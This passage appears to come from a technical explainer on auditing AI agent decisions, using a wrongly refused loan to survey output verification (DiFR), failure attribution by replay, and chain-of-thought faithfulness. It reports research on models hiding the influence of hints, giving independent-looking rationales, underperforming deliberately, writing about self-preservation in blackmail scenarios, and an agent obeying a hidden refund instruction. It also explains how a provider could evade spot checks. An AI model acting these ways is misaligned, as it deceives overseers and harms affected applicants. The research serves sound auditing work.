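An auditor who knows how large ordinary numerical differences are can check whether a logged reply departs from the expected one by more than that, so she may not need identical bits. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this in *DiFR*. The method requires the model's weights, the full text, the sampler's settings and the seed.

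The auditor feeds the logged prompt and reply through her own trusted copy of the model, which gives her the logits at every position. From the seed she regenerates the Gumbel noise and works out which token the sampler should have picked. She then compares the expected token *e* with the recorded token *r*:

score = (ℓₑ + T × gₑ) − (ℓᵣ + T × gᵣ)

The score is zero if the two tokens are the same. Otherwise it measures how far the recorded token was from being chosen. Because the auditor always continues from the recorded text, one differing token doesn't affect all the later comparisons, as it would in an ordinary rerun.

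For the loan, the totals were 2.5 for "decline" and 2.1 for "approve". If the log records "decline", the score is zero. If someone changed the entry to "approve", the score would be 0.4. How suspicious that is depends on the model and the hardware. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests of Llama 3.1 8B, honest runs scored above 0.15 on at most about one token in a thousand, even on different processors. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, when one type of processor generated the text and another checked it, about one token in a hundred scored above 0.6. A single token scoring 0.4 would therefore be a reason to look further with the Llama model, but close to meaningless with the Qwen model on mixed processors.

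The method therefore averages scores over many tokens. With the same seed, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest runs and the auditor's copy, and where they differed there were usually only two or three candidates. Karvonen and colleagues then introduced faults, such as storing the weights in 4 bits instead of 16, which a provider might do to save money. With 300 tokens from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a batch from the compressed model scored higher than an honest batch more than 99.9% of the time. Compressing the server's cache to 8 bits was a subtler fault and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The standard score could reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 on this model when the hardware matched, but not when the honest runs came from a mixture of hardware, even with 10,000 tokens.

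A letter of refusal might be 50 tokens long. The method could establish that the bank's provider had been running the right model over a month of decisions, but it would provide much less evidence about one applicant's letter.

Karvonen and colleagues also tried the method on five companies that sell access to Llama 3.1 8B. They requested greedy decoding, which needs no seed, and collected about half a million tokens from each company. Groq's output was close to that of the uncompressed model. SiliconFlow's resembled that of an 8-bit version, as advertised. The other three diverged more, but at least two of them used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the difference. A high score means something differs from the auditor's copy, but the cause may be the text around the prompt rather than the model.

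A dishonest provider could defeat such spot checks by running the full model only for requests at temperature 0. To check ordinary traffic, an outsider needs the seed, the provider's sampling method and the model's weights. The bank doesn't have the weights of a closed model it rents, so it can't use DiFR to check it. The provider could use DiFR on its own service or let an independent evaluator do so.

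### Cryptographic proofs and fingerprints

A zero-knowledge proof would in principle remove the need to share the weights, but it still takes far too much computing for routine use. According to Karvonen and colleagues, one system took 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. At that rate, a 50-token refusal letter would take about 37 hours. They also cite an estimate for another system, with a 13-billion-parameter model, of 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving for a 2,000-token reply. Checking a reply with DiFR usually takes less computing time than generating it, because a model can process a finished text three to five times as fast as it can generate one.

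Karvonen and colleagues also offer a cheaper check for providers willing to store a little more data. As the model runs, the provider saves a short summary of its internal values, called a fingerprint, and the auditor compares it with the values in her own copy of the model. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights, and the auditor doesn't need the seed. But a fingerprint can't prove that the model wrote the text. An employee could write a refusal by hand, feed it through the genuine model and save valid fingerprints. The check on tokens is harder to fool this way, because text written by a person would rarely match the choices that the seed determines.

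### What a match establishes

A replay that reproduces the loan agent's whole reply is good evidence that the reply wasn't forged and that no document is missing from the record. It is weaker evidence that the bank used exactly the model it names. Karvonen and colleagues found that when a provider's set-up was only slightly wrong, more than 95% of its tokens often still matched those from the correct set-up. A compressed model, or the same model at a slightly different temperature, could easily produce the same single word, such as "decline".

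A match also can't show that the software was working properly. Qin and colleagues point out that a server can satisfy their definition of determinism while returning the wrong logits every time. Karvonen and colleagues mention a fault that went unnoticed for weeks, in which Anthropic's service sometimes failed to choose the most likely tokens and put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts. An exact replay on the same software would reproduce a mistake like this. An auditor has a better chance of finding it with a separate implementation that she trusts, even though its results will never match the original's to the last bit. An investigator may therefore want to rerun the input on the original stack to test the record and on an independent stack to test the software.

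Neither kind explains the refusal, because both leave the inputs as they were.

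## Whether changed reruns find the step that caused an outcome

The loan agent takes only three steps, so an investigator can change each one in turn and run the agent again. Other agents take dozens or hundreds of steps, and testing them all takes many reruns. A shortcut is to read the log, or have a language model read it, and name the step that went wrong.

### Reading the log alone

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested this shortcut on Who&When, a benchmark the team assembled from 184 failures of 127 systems of cooperating agents. It defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent 84 hours reading the logs to find these errors, but nobody reran the systems, so the labels are expert opinions about what a rerun would show. The experts were unsure about 15%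 to 30% of their first annotations, and discussed these until they agreed.

GPT-4o correctly named the responsible agent 53.5% of the time when it read a whole log at once. Its best accuracy at naming the exact step was 14.2%, when it read the log one step at a time. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, its accuracy at naming the step was close to zero.

Later methods do much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to map which steps used the results of earlier ones, then trace suspected errors through the map. At best, this method named the right step 52.7% of the time on Who&When. Better models alone don't explain the gain, because three recent models that read the whole log without such a map named the right step only 14.7% to 17.9% of the time. Long runs remain difficult. On software engineering tasks in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon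 Agents More Reliable* (2026), GPT-5.5 named the exact step 21.9% of the time and came within three steps 48.7% of the time.

Deng and colleagues scored 80.3% on text runs from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. Its labels have a firmer basis than expert opinion. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's developers inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed, so they knew which step was at fault. But Xu and Gao showed in *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) that the wording of the inserted errors can reveal which steps they are in. In the two systems that record the agent's reasoning, a simple classifier that read the reasoning one step at a time found 95% to 100% of the errors. In one of these systems, GPT-4.1 read the whole log and found 58.8%.

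The classifier saw only one step at a time, so it could not have diagnosed mistakes by comparing steps. In one run, the agent declared a book ready to be placed, although an earlier step had noted that the book wasn't there. Spotting that mistake requires seeing both steps. A high score on these systems may therefore come from recognising how inserted errors are worded, which would not help with mistakes an agent made by itself.

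### When no step was decisive

On some tests, a rule can often identify the decisive step without using anything recorded in the run. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied simulated customer-service agents and found that, on three groups of failures, always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. In most of these failures, the agent had given up and handed the customer to a human, and the labels by convention marked the point where it gave up as the decisive step.

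Naagarajan and Streif also used replay to look for decisive steps. After each change the agent made to the database, they checked whether the correct actions could still produce the right final state. They counted the first change that made this impossible as the decisive step. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) had one. On 38 failures with such a step, the best rule based on position alone identified it 44% of the time, compared with 43% for random guessing.

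An accuracy figure means little unless it is compared with a simple rule, such as always naming the first or last step. On Who&When, the last-step rule is right only 12% of the time for the hand-built system, but that still beats the best original result, about 9%. On the automatically generated systems, always naming the first step is right 16% of the time, while the best published method is right 52% of the time, so some methods clearly benefit from reading the log.

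A more basic problem is that replay often finds no decisive step. If the loan agent never looks at the credit file, there may be no single step where the decision went wrong, since the agent could have looked at any time before it replied. Any choice of step would then be a convention. The share varies a great deal. In one simulated airline, replay found a decisive step in 35% of one model's failures and in none of another's.

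### Resampling a step and running forward

Shah's Causal Agent Replay uses experiments rather than judgement to find the step that caused an outcome. It keeps the run as recorded up to a chosen step, makes one of five kinds of change there, and lets the agent continue.

| Change | Example in the loan case |
|---|---|
| Draw the step again from the same model | The agent chooses again whether to call the calculator |
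| Force a particular action | The agent has to call the calculator |
| Replace what a tool returned | The calculator returns £410 a month instead of £310 |
| Edit the history the agent sees | The note that the applicant is between jobs disappears |
| Switch the model | A different model takes over from this step |

The method is based on the first kind of change, resampling, because nobody has to guess what the agent should have done. The program samples the step again, runs the agent from there to the end, repeats this many times, and counts the bad outcomes. If the agent usually does better than it did in the recorded run, the recorded choice at that step may be to blame.

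Redrawing an irrelevant early step can make it appear to matter, because the agent then makes every later choice again and gets another chance at the step that did matter. Shah addresses this with a point-of-commitment rule, which selects the latest step at which redrawing still changes the outcome by more than chance would explain. In his example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent decides to obey, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The rule selects the decision to obey, because the agent is already committed to the refund when it issues it.

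### Sharing blame between steps

Some failures require two mistakes. Suppose the loan agent retrieves the file of someone with the same name as the applicant, then skips the identity check that would have caught the error. It wrongly refuses the loan only if it makes both mistakes. Suppose also that each mistake happens 30% of the time when the agent takes that step again.

If the agent takes both steps again, the probability of the wrongful refusal is 0.09 (0.3 × 0.3). It is 0.3 if one mistake stays in place and 1 if both do, so the two mistakes together raise the probability by 0.91. Correcting either mistake while the other stays lowers it from 1 to 0.3, so each mistake seems responsible for 0.70. These separate effects add up to 1.40, more than the 0.91 that the two mistakes account for together.

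The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, avoids this. It adds the mistakes in every possible order and averages what each contributes. Retrieving the wrong file adds 0.21 if it comes first and 0.70 if it comes second:

½ × (0.30 − 0.09) + ½ × (1 − 0.30) = 0.455

The skipped check gets the same share, and the two shares add up to exactly 0.91. Shah planted a two-step failure with this total in a simulated run that also had an irrelevant step. His program assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the two responsible steps, and about zero to the irrelevant one.

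The equal split comes from the arithmetic and isn't a moral judgement. The bank might still consider skipping the check the worse mistake, because the check existed only to catch such errors.

These calculations need many reruns. Each extra step doubles the number of combinations, so Shah's program tries a random selection of orders. Even without Shapley values, 20 reruns for each of 60 steps makes 1,200 partial runs. In *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, Cha, Weon and Kang (2026) trained a small model to predict which events in a log would matter if someone replayed the run without them. On kinds of log it hadn't seen in training, its top five predictions included about 93% of the most important events, compared with about 45% for random choices. This is a sensible way to decide which reruns to do. But Cha and colleagues point out that importance depends on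 the change being tested, so an event that matters when it's deleted might not matter when it's reworded.

### A chain with a known answer

The surest way to test these methods is to run them on a system where the causes of the outcome are already known. Mahale built such a system from four steps, each of which outputs 0 or 1.

1. A coin toss that affects nothing.
2. A retrieval, also decided by a coin toss.
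3. Another coin toss that affects nothing.
4. A tool call, which copies the retrieval with probability *q* = 0.9 and does the opposite otherwise.

The outcome gives the retrieval a weight of *w* = 0.5 and the tool call the rest:

outcome = 0.5 × retrieval + 0.5 × tool call

In the recorded run, the retrieval and the tool call are both 1, so the outcome is 1. The retrieval is the decisive step because it affects the outcome directly and through the tool call, which copies it.

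Suppose the investigator redraws the first coin toss and reruns every later step with fresh noise. The retrieval is then equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the tool call follows it, so the outcome averages 0.5. The coin toss gets an effect of −0.50 even though it influences nothing. Redrawing the retrieval also gives an average of 0.5, so the retrieval gets −0.50 too. If she redraws the second coin toss instead, the retrieval stays at 1 and the tool call copies it nine times in ten, so the outcome averages 0.95. That toss and the tool call both get −0.05.

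| Step | Effect with fresh noise | Effect with the same noise |
|---|---|---|
| First coin toss | −0.50 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Second coin toss | −0.05 | 0 |
| Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Mahale proves that the first coin toss and the retrieval have equal effects on every run of this chain, so more reruns with fresh noise would never tell them apart.

Reruns avoid this problem if they reuse the recorded noise in all later steps, as the same-noise reruns of a single decision do. Redrawing a coin toss then leaves the retrieval and the tool call unchanged, so its effect is exactly zero, but redrawing the retrieval still changes the tool call, because the tool call copies whatever it receives.

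But in about one recorded run in ten, the noise makes the tool call take the opposite value from the retrieval. In such a run the retrieval might be 1 and the tool call 0, for an outcome of 0.5. If the investigator redraws the retrieval and gets 0, the same noise turns the tool call into 1, and the outcome is still 0.5. The retrieval's measured effect is zero, the same as a coin toss's. Drawing fresh noise doesn't reveal an effect either, because the recorded outcome already equals the average of 0.5.

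The retrieval did influence these runs. She can show this by redrawing the retrieval while holding the tool call at its recorded value of 0. The outcome then averages 0.25, a fall of 0.25. In the ordinary same-noise rerun, an opposite change in the tool call hid this direct effect.

The effects cancel exactly only because the two weights are equal, which Mahale chose as the worst case for his method. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the retrieval would have an effect of −0.10 on these runs, which is misleadingly small but not zero. Exact cancellation is therefore probably rare in real agents, but partial cancellation may be common. In the loan case, a lower income figure might count against the applicant directly but also lead the agent to offer her a cheaper loan. An investigator who found that the figure made little difference could easily conclude that the agent had ignored it.

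Resampling also fails for a step that always produces the same result. With *q* = 1, the tool call always copies the retrieval, so redrawing it changes nothing and resampling assigns it an effect of zero, although it supplies half of the outcome. Redrawing a model call at temperature 0 also changes nothing when the serving stack is stable. Mahale advises investigators to report how often redrawing a step changed it, because a zero for a step that never changed doesn't measure the step's effect. To test such a step, an investigator has to force a different action.

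### Where the outcome was sealed and what made the difference

Mahale also ran Shah's point-of-commitment rule on 60 runs of the chain, and it identified the tool call every time. In 52 of those runs, however, the retrieval had the largest same-noise effect. So two reasonable methods disagreed on most runs of a four-step system whose workings are completely known.

The point-of-commitment rule and the same-noise effect pick different steps because they measure different things. The point-of-commitment rule finds the step after which the outcome could no longer change. This was the tool call, since there was still a small chance of a different result before it and none afterwards. The same-noise effect finds the step whose own result made the difference, which was the retrieval, because the tool call mostly passed on what the retrieval had given it.

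Both answers can be useful. Suppose the loan agent retrieves another person's file and, several steps later, writes "decline". If the agent would still sometimes have approved the loan at the last step, that step settled the outcome, and a bank that wants to stop such refusals before they go out should put its check there. But the wrong file led to the refusal, and an applicant who wants her record corrected needs to know about it. Mahale calls both answers defensible and says a company reporting a cause should state which question it answered.

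Another problem with the point-of-commitment rule is that its answer can depend on the number of reruns. In the chain, the tool call's effect is only −0.05. With 20 reruns per step, noise would usually hide an effect this small, and the latest step with a clear effect would be the retrieval. With several hundred, it would be the tool call, so an investigator could change the official cause of a failure by paying for more reruns.

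### Repairs and lucky reruns

Engineers who debug an agent often care more about whether a correction works than about blame. They replace a suspect step with a better one, rerun the agent from that point, and count a success as evidence that they found the fault. But the agent might have succeeded on a second try without the correction.

*Repair or Resample?* measured how often such outcomes change when a run is simply repeated. Its 600 runs of multi-agent systems on web tasks included 536 failures, and 6.9% of these became successes within three complete reruns without any correction. The paper also reran 54 successful runs from this set three times each. Of these 162 reruns, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once. The model's temperature was 0 in all runs and reruns.

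One of these successes was a guess. The task was to find how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago over ten years, and the web pages the agents opened didn't contain the data. On a rerun, the system answered 30%, with a note that the figure was based on general weather patterns. The checker accepted the answer because it happened to be right.

Targeted corrections did better in the same study. A monitor watched for symptoms such as a broken constraint or an action repeated without progress. When it found one, the software used the log to restore the run to that point and gave the agent advice about the symptom. One such attempt per failure repaired 20.2% of the failures. Intervening at a random step without advice repaired 3.7%, and at the last step 1.3%. The difference is too large to be luck, but the experiment doesn't show how much of it came from choosing the right step and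 how much from the advice.

Some methods make it easier to mistake luck for a cause. In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) asked a language model for three replacements for each step of a failed run, and called the step responsible if any of the three led to success. If an agent recovers by itself one time in five, any given step would be called responsible about half the time (1 − 0.8³ = 49%).

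Bonagiri and colleagues report repairs for 555 of 1,299 failures, or 42.7%. They executed the changed run only for coding tasks, which account for 201 of the repairs, so only those changes were shown to work. For the other 354, in arithmetic, web search and medical browsing, they predicted the new outcome instead of rerunning the task, which is weaker evidence. In the coding tasks, simply asking the model to revise its answer repaired 80% of failures, about twice as many as their own method, though with larger changes to the code.

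### A diagnosis tested against a placebo

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) added the missing control. They simulated the back office of an online shop, where agents pay compensation for late deliveries, handle product recalls and record damaged stock. The simulation is deterministic, so their software can restore any earlier state by repeating the agent's actions and checking that every result matches the original exactly.

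The test of each diagnosis has four stages:

1. A language model reads the complete log of a failed run, knowing that it failed but not why. It chooses one step and one replacement action.
2. The software restores the shop to its state just before that step and carries out the replacement.
3. The original agent continues by itself, five times over, and a program checks each final result to the cent.
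4. The software repeats the process with the agent's original action in place of the replacement. This is the placebo.

The score is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate with the placebo. The model can only change what the agent does at one moment. It can't pass the agent a message, because the software discards or shortens free text.

In the placebo runs, the software picked steps at random and repeated the agent's own action, and the agent then succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without this control, that 27.7% would have looked like an effect of the diagnosis.

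Canale and Soulis tested 13 models on 62 failures, which averaged 66 steps. Grok 4.7 scored highest, with an improvement of 51.3 percentage points (plus or minus about 12), and the lowest score was 32.3 points. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking means little. There were five failures that no model repaired. Some failures may combine several independent mistakes that a single action can't undo.

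Individual diagnoses were less reliable than these averages suggest. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same 62 failures a second time, it chose the same step for 74% of them, and its score on an individual failure changed by 21 points on average. This variation matters more to a loan applicant than the ranking does, because she has only one refusal to explain. An investigator would do better to collect several diagnoses and test each with a rerun than to trust the first.

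Agreement among models was also a poor substitute for testing. GPT-6 Astra matched the other models' most common choice of step in 87% of cases, more than any other model did, but it ranked eighth at repairing failures. Always choosing the last step reduced GPT-6.1 Sol's score from 45.2 to 28.1.

### Diagnosing afterwards and intervening in time

Canale and Soulis also had five models supervise runs as they happened. The supervisor saw each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, before the agent carried it out, and could replace one action per run. It wasn't told whether the run would fail. The researchers mixed in 25 runs that had succeeded, to see whether supervisors would interfere with them.

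Four of the five models had also diagnosed the same 62 failures afterwards. Three did about equally well at both jobs, but GPT-6.1 Sol fell from 45.2 points to 30.6, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The best supervisors were Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model with public weights. The data don't show which of the two was better.

The limited choice of moments to intervene doesn't seem to explain GPT-6.1 Sol's drop, because 90% of its later diagnoses named a step at which it could also have intervened live. Sol tended to step in early and make the agent read another document or order. Interventions of this kind made up 81% of its interventions on failing runs, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. After the reading, the agent still had many chances to make a mistake. This result comes from one model in one simulation, and the other three showed no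 clear gap, so it doesn't establish a general rule.

It does give a reason for caution when assigning responsibility. An investigator who knows a loan was wrongly refused can look back and find an obvious place to step in. The officer who watched the agent had to judge each action without knowing how the run would end, so the fix may not have been obvious to him.

### What a successful repair proves

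A repair that outperforms its placebo is strong evidence that a different action at that step would have been enough to change the result, but it doesn't show that the failure began there.

In one failure that Canale and Soulis studied, an agent worked out compensation for late deliveries and sent the customer an email that the checker rejected as missing or incomplete. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded at least four times out of five, compared with once out of five with the original email. Two other models went back to step 34 and made the agent look up an order. The agent then succeeded three times out of five, compared with none for the placebo. Both corrections are real repairs, so a benchmark that accepts only one step as correct would have marked one of them wrong.

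Canale and Soulis say that an effective intervention isn't the same as a root cause. If an agent skips the company's policy at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40, correcting either step can repair the run. The mistake began at step 5, but the score gives just as much credit for entering the right amount at step 40 as for following the policy at step 5.

A model can repair a failure without understanding the mistake. In some tasks, part of the information was in photographs and QR codes. Two of the 13 models could read only text, but they repaired failures on these tasks about as well as the others did. In about half of these failures, the agent had never opened an image, and a model could fix that by telling the agent to open one, without knowing what the image contained.

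In the loan case, if the investigator replaces the agent's last action with "approve", she changes the outcome every time but learns nothing about why the agent declined. Forcing the agent to read the second page of the credit file is more informative, because the agent still has to reach its own decision. In general, a repair explains more when it changes less and lets the agent decide the remaining steps.

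To call a changed outcome a repair, an investigator also has to know the right outcome. The simulated shop has an exact list of the refunds each customer is owed. No such list exists for loans, so she first has to show that the bank's policy and the applicant's true circumstances supported approving the loan.

### Where the world can be put back

Nearly all of this evidence comes from settings where an experimenter can restore an earlier state. Shah validated his method on invented causal systems and used stand-ins for real tools. Mahale's chain is four lines of algebra. He has published a plan for testing whether ordinary monitoring tools find true causes but hasn't yet run the test. In their survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, Liu and Li (2026) rank counterfactual reruns as the strongest evidence of what a step contributed, but warn that the comparison is only as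 precise as the restored state.

*Repair or Resample?* tested replay outside a simulation, on web tasks. The researchers restored each failed run up to the step where it went wrong and let it continue without a correction. The same failure occurred 81% of the time, compared with 68% when they restarted the whole task. In one case, Wikipedia answered the agent's request in the original run but rejected it in the replay because there had been too many requests. A correction tested then could have failed for a reason unrelated to the agent.

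Rare failures are difficult to study even in a perfect simulation. Canale and Soulis kept only failures that the agent usually repeated. When they tried to collect such failures from a stronger agent, 210 attempts produced only three that looked systematic, and in replays the agent succeeded 60% to 80% of the time without any help. If an agent recovers 80% of the time with a placebo, even the best correction can add only 20 percentage points, and distinguishing a good correction from a useless one would take a great many reruns. But an incident under investigation may well have happened only once in a thousand runs. Fresh reruns would then mostly show the agent behaving well, and the investigator would need the recorded noise to reproduce the failure at all.

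The loan agent is an easier case than most because it needs only a calculator and a stored credit file. An investigator could resample each of its steps hundreds of times. If the bank had instead used an agent to negotiate repayments with the applicant by email, the investigator could restore the agent's side of the conversation but could not find out how the applicant would have replied to a different first message.

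## Whether the reasoning written in a log shows the real reasons

Investigators would need fewer reruns if the log already contained the reasons. Many current models write a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before an answer or action, and a bank can store it in the log. Suppose the loan agent wrote that the applicant could afford £310 a month but that the default from six years ago was too serious to overlook. This seems to be the explanation that replay couldn't provide, because it gives a cause in plain English that the applicant could dispute.

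But the model produced the written reasoning one token at a time, just as it produced the refusal. How much the reasoning explains depends on its faithfulness, which is how closely it matches what produced the output. If the postcode also lowered the score for "approve" but the reasoning mentions only the default, the logged explanation is plausible but omits a real cause.

### Planting a hint

To test faithfulness, researchers need a case in which they already know one of the causes, so they plant a hint. Young (2026) did this in *Lie to Me*, using 498 multiple-choice questions and 12 reasoning models with public weights.

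1. The model answers a question with no hint.
2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the model switches to the answer in the hint, Young counts the hint as having influenced it.
4. For those cases only, another language model reads the chain of thought and judges whether it admits relying on the hint.

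The first three steps are a counterfactual rerun, and the fourth compares its result with what the model wrote.

Young's design follows an experiment that Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned only 25% of the hints that had changed its answers, and DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 39%. When training had rewarded models for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites earlier examples of models using a hint to answer a question while writing that they saw none.

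The newer experiment gave higher figures. Across 10,276 answers influenced by a hint, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not noticeably more faithful, but the rate varied greatly with the type of hint.

| Content of the hint | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
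| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question give this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

The models most often acknowledged hints that involved breaking a rule and least often acknowledged social pressure. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. These results suggest that if the loan agent had found a note from an earlier session saying it had leaned towards refusal, it might well have followed the note without mentioning it.

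### How much the percentages depend on the test

Young's result for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice the figure from 2025. He attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The two figures come from different tests, so the increase should not be read as progress.

The choice of judge has a similar effect. With Claude Sonnet 4, Young's main judge, the acknowledgement rate for hints about the professor was 53.9%. It was 97.3% with his second method, which searched the reasoning for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. A phrase search can't distinguish reasoning that only mentions the professor from reasoning that acknowledges the professor's opinion changed the answer. An auditor who searched the loan agent's reasoning for "postcode" would have the same problem.

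Some models may also have switched to the hinted answer by chance, since Young ran each version of a question once and had no placebo, such as an irrelevant sentence in place of the hint. A sixth type of hint, which only reordered the options, gives a rough idea of how often this happens. After it, 186 of 5,976 answers switched to the target. Chance switches at that rate would hardly affect the results for the answer key, which influenced 3,232 answers. They could explain a good part of the 650 that changed after the hint about an earlier conversation, and a model can't be expected to acknowledge a hint that had no effect.

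To account for chance, OpenAI researchers Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, run each question 30 times with the change and 30 times without it. Their earlier rule kept every question on which the change seemed to have a positive effect, which by luck would include about half of the questions on which it had no effect. They now use 60% of the runs to decide whether the effect is large enough to count, and the other 40% to measure whether the reasoning reveals it. Under the old rule, one model had seemed to become less open about deliberately underperforming as its training went on. The new rule showed that the model was hardly underperforming later in training, so there was little for its reasoning to reveal.

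Even a perfect score would show only that the model reported the cause the researchers planted. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* found that models can appear faithful while leaving out other factors needed to solve the task. An agent may accurately report that an old default influenced its decision but not mention that the postcode did too.

### When a model has to write things down

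Defenders of written reasoning reply that it doesn't have to be complete to be useful. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan and colleagues, argues that faithfulness is unnecessary for most practical purposes. It gives the example of a model that does long multiplication without writing that 2 × 2 = 4. The model's reasoning leaves out part of the computation, but a reader who knows that 2 × 2 = 4 can still follow it. Guan and colleagues therefore measure monitorability, which is how well a reader can predict something about a model's behaviour from what it wrote.

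A related argument is that written reasoning is most informative when a model can't do the task without it. If the loan agent had to combine twenty debts with different interest rates, it would probably need to write down intermediate totals, and an auditor could check them. Following a hint takes no such work, so the hint experiment tests written reasoning where it is least likely to be informative. This argument reasonably supports using written reasoning to detect complicated plots. It helps the loan applicant less, because relying on a postcode is as easy as following a hint, and the agent could do it without writing anything down.

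The argument also depends on models needing written reasoning for some tasks, and that need is shrinking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can do many more tasks without it than earlier models could. The UK's AI Security Institute suggested that the length of task Astra can handle this way may have grown about tenfold.

Astra's reasoning was also less informative than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's tests include a version of the hint experiment in which a second model reads the reasoning and judges whether a planted change influenced the answer. Astra scored lower at most lengths of reasoning, mainly because it wrote less and sometimes wrote nothing. When both models wrote a similar amount, the gap largely closed on most of the tests, but not on two of them. One of the two was a set of health questions in which the planted change was a patient's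 opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but in its reasoning Astra gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale".

Astra's final answers to the same health questions cited the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so an investigator should read the final answers as well as the reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in innocent-looking text. But it found that Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning when told to, which makes the reasoning weaker evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

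### Reasoning that outsiders cannot read

AI providers often withhold a model's full reasoning from customers or give them a summary instead. If a bank rents its model from such a provider, its log may contain only another program's summary of the reasoning the model wrote.

Young searched the models' reasoning and final answers separately for words connected with the hint. On average, these words appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning and 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a companion study, found that models mentioned the hint only in their reasoning in 55.4% of influenced cases and nowhere in 11.8%. These searches count any mention, so they overstate how often models admitted an influence. Even so, in more than half of the influenced cases, someone who saw only the answer would have missed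 the only written sign that the hint had played a part.

Professional evaluators face the same restriction. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw Astra's reasoning for two of its three days of testing. Apollo had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5 as the comparison when measuring how often Astra wrote that it was being tested.

### Redrawing one sentence

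Someone who has the reasoning and the model can test whether a particular sentence affected the answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resample the sentence many times, as Shah does with a step of an agent's run, and compare the resulting answers with those the model gives when the original sentence is kept.

Suppose the loan agent wrote "The old default is a serious concern" halfway through its reasoning. When it continues from that sentence, it approves the loan 20% of the time. The investigator then redraws the sentence 100 times. In half of the redraws the agent says much the same thing in other words, which tests nothing, so she sets those aside. In the other 50 it writes something different, for example about the applicant's steady job, and approves the loan 80% of the time. Bogdan and colleagues measure the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure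 of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.2) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.8) ≈ 0.83

A sentence that made no difference would score zero. Setting aside near-copies matters because some sentences come back in almost the same form every time. The sentences with the largest effects were typically ones where the model made a plan or reconsidered its approach.

This test can miss a sentence's influence if the model makes the same point later. The agent might skip the default at first, then raise it three lines later and still decline, which makes the original sentence seem unimportant. Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore redraw again whenever the idea reappears. They count the redraws needed to keep the idea out and measure the effect on the answer once the idea is absent from the whole text. Some planning statements were hard to remove, but removing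 them had a large effect on the answer.

Researchers also applied resampling to scenarios in which a model could resort to blackmail. In some runs the model wrote about preserving itself. Removing those sentences had little effect on whether it chose blackmail, although a reader would naturally take them as its motive. A stated motive can appear in the log and fit the action without having driven it.

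Unmentioned hints instead shifted the reasoning slightly at many points, and the effect persisted after the researchers removed the hint. In the loan case, the postcode might make each remark about the applicant slightly less favourable without ever appearing in the text. Redrawing any one of those remarks would show a small effect but not the source of the bias. The investigator has to change the postcode itself to find that.

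Resampling takes a lot of computation. With 100 redraws for each of 200 sentences, the model has to complete its reasoning 20,000 times. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also objects that resampling replaces the reasoning it is meant to explain with new reasoning. The paper proposes AttriCoT, which masks parts of the existing text and estimates how each earlier part affected each later one. The difference resembles the one between same-noise and fresh-noise reruns. Masking is better suited to explaining the text in the log, while resampling shows what the model tends to do from a given point. Most outsiders can do neither with a closed model, because they would need its full reasoning and a way to restart it in the middle.

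### What the Hugging Face investigators read

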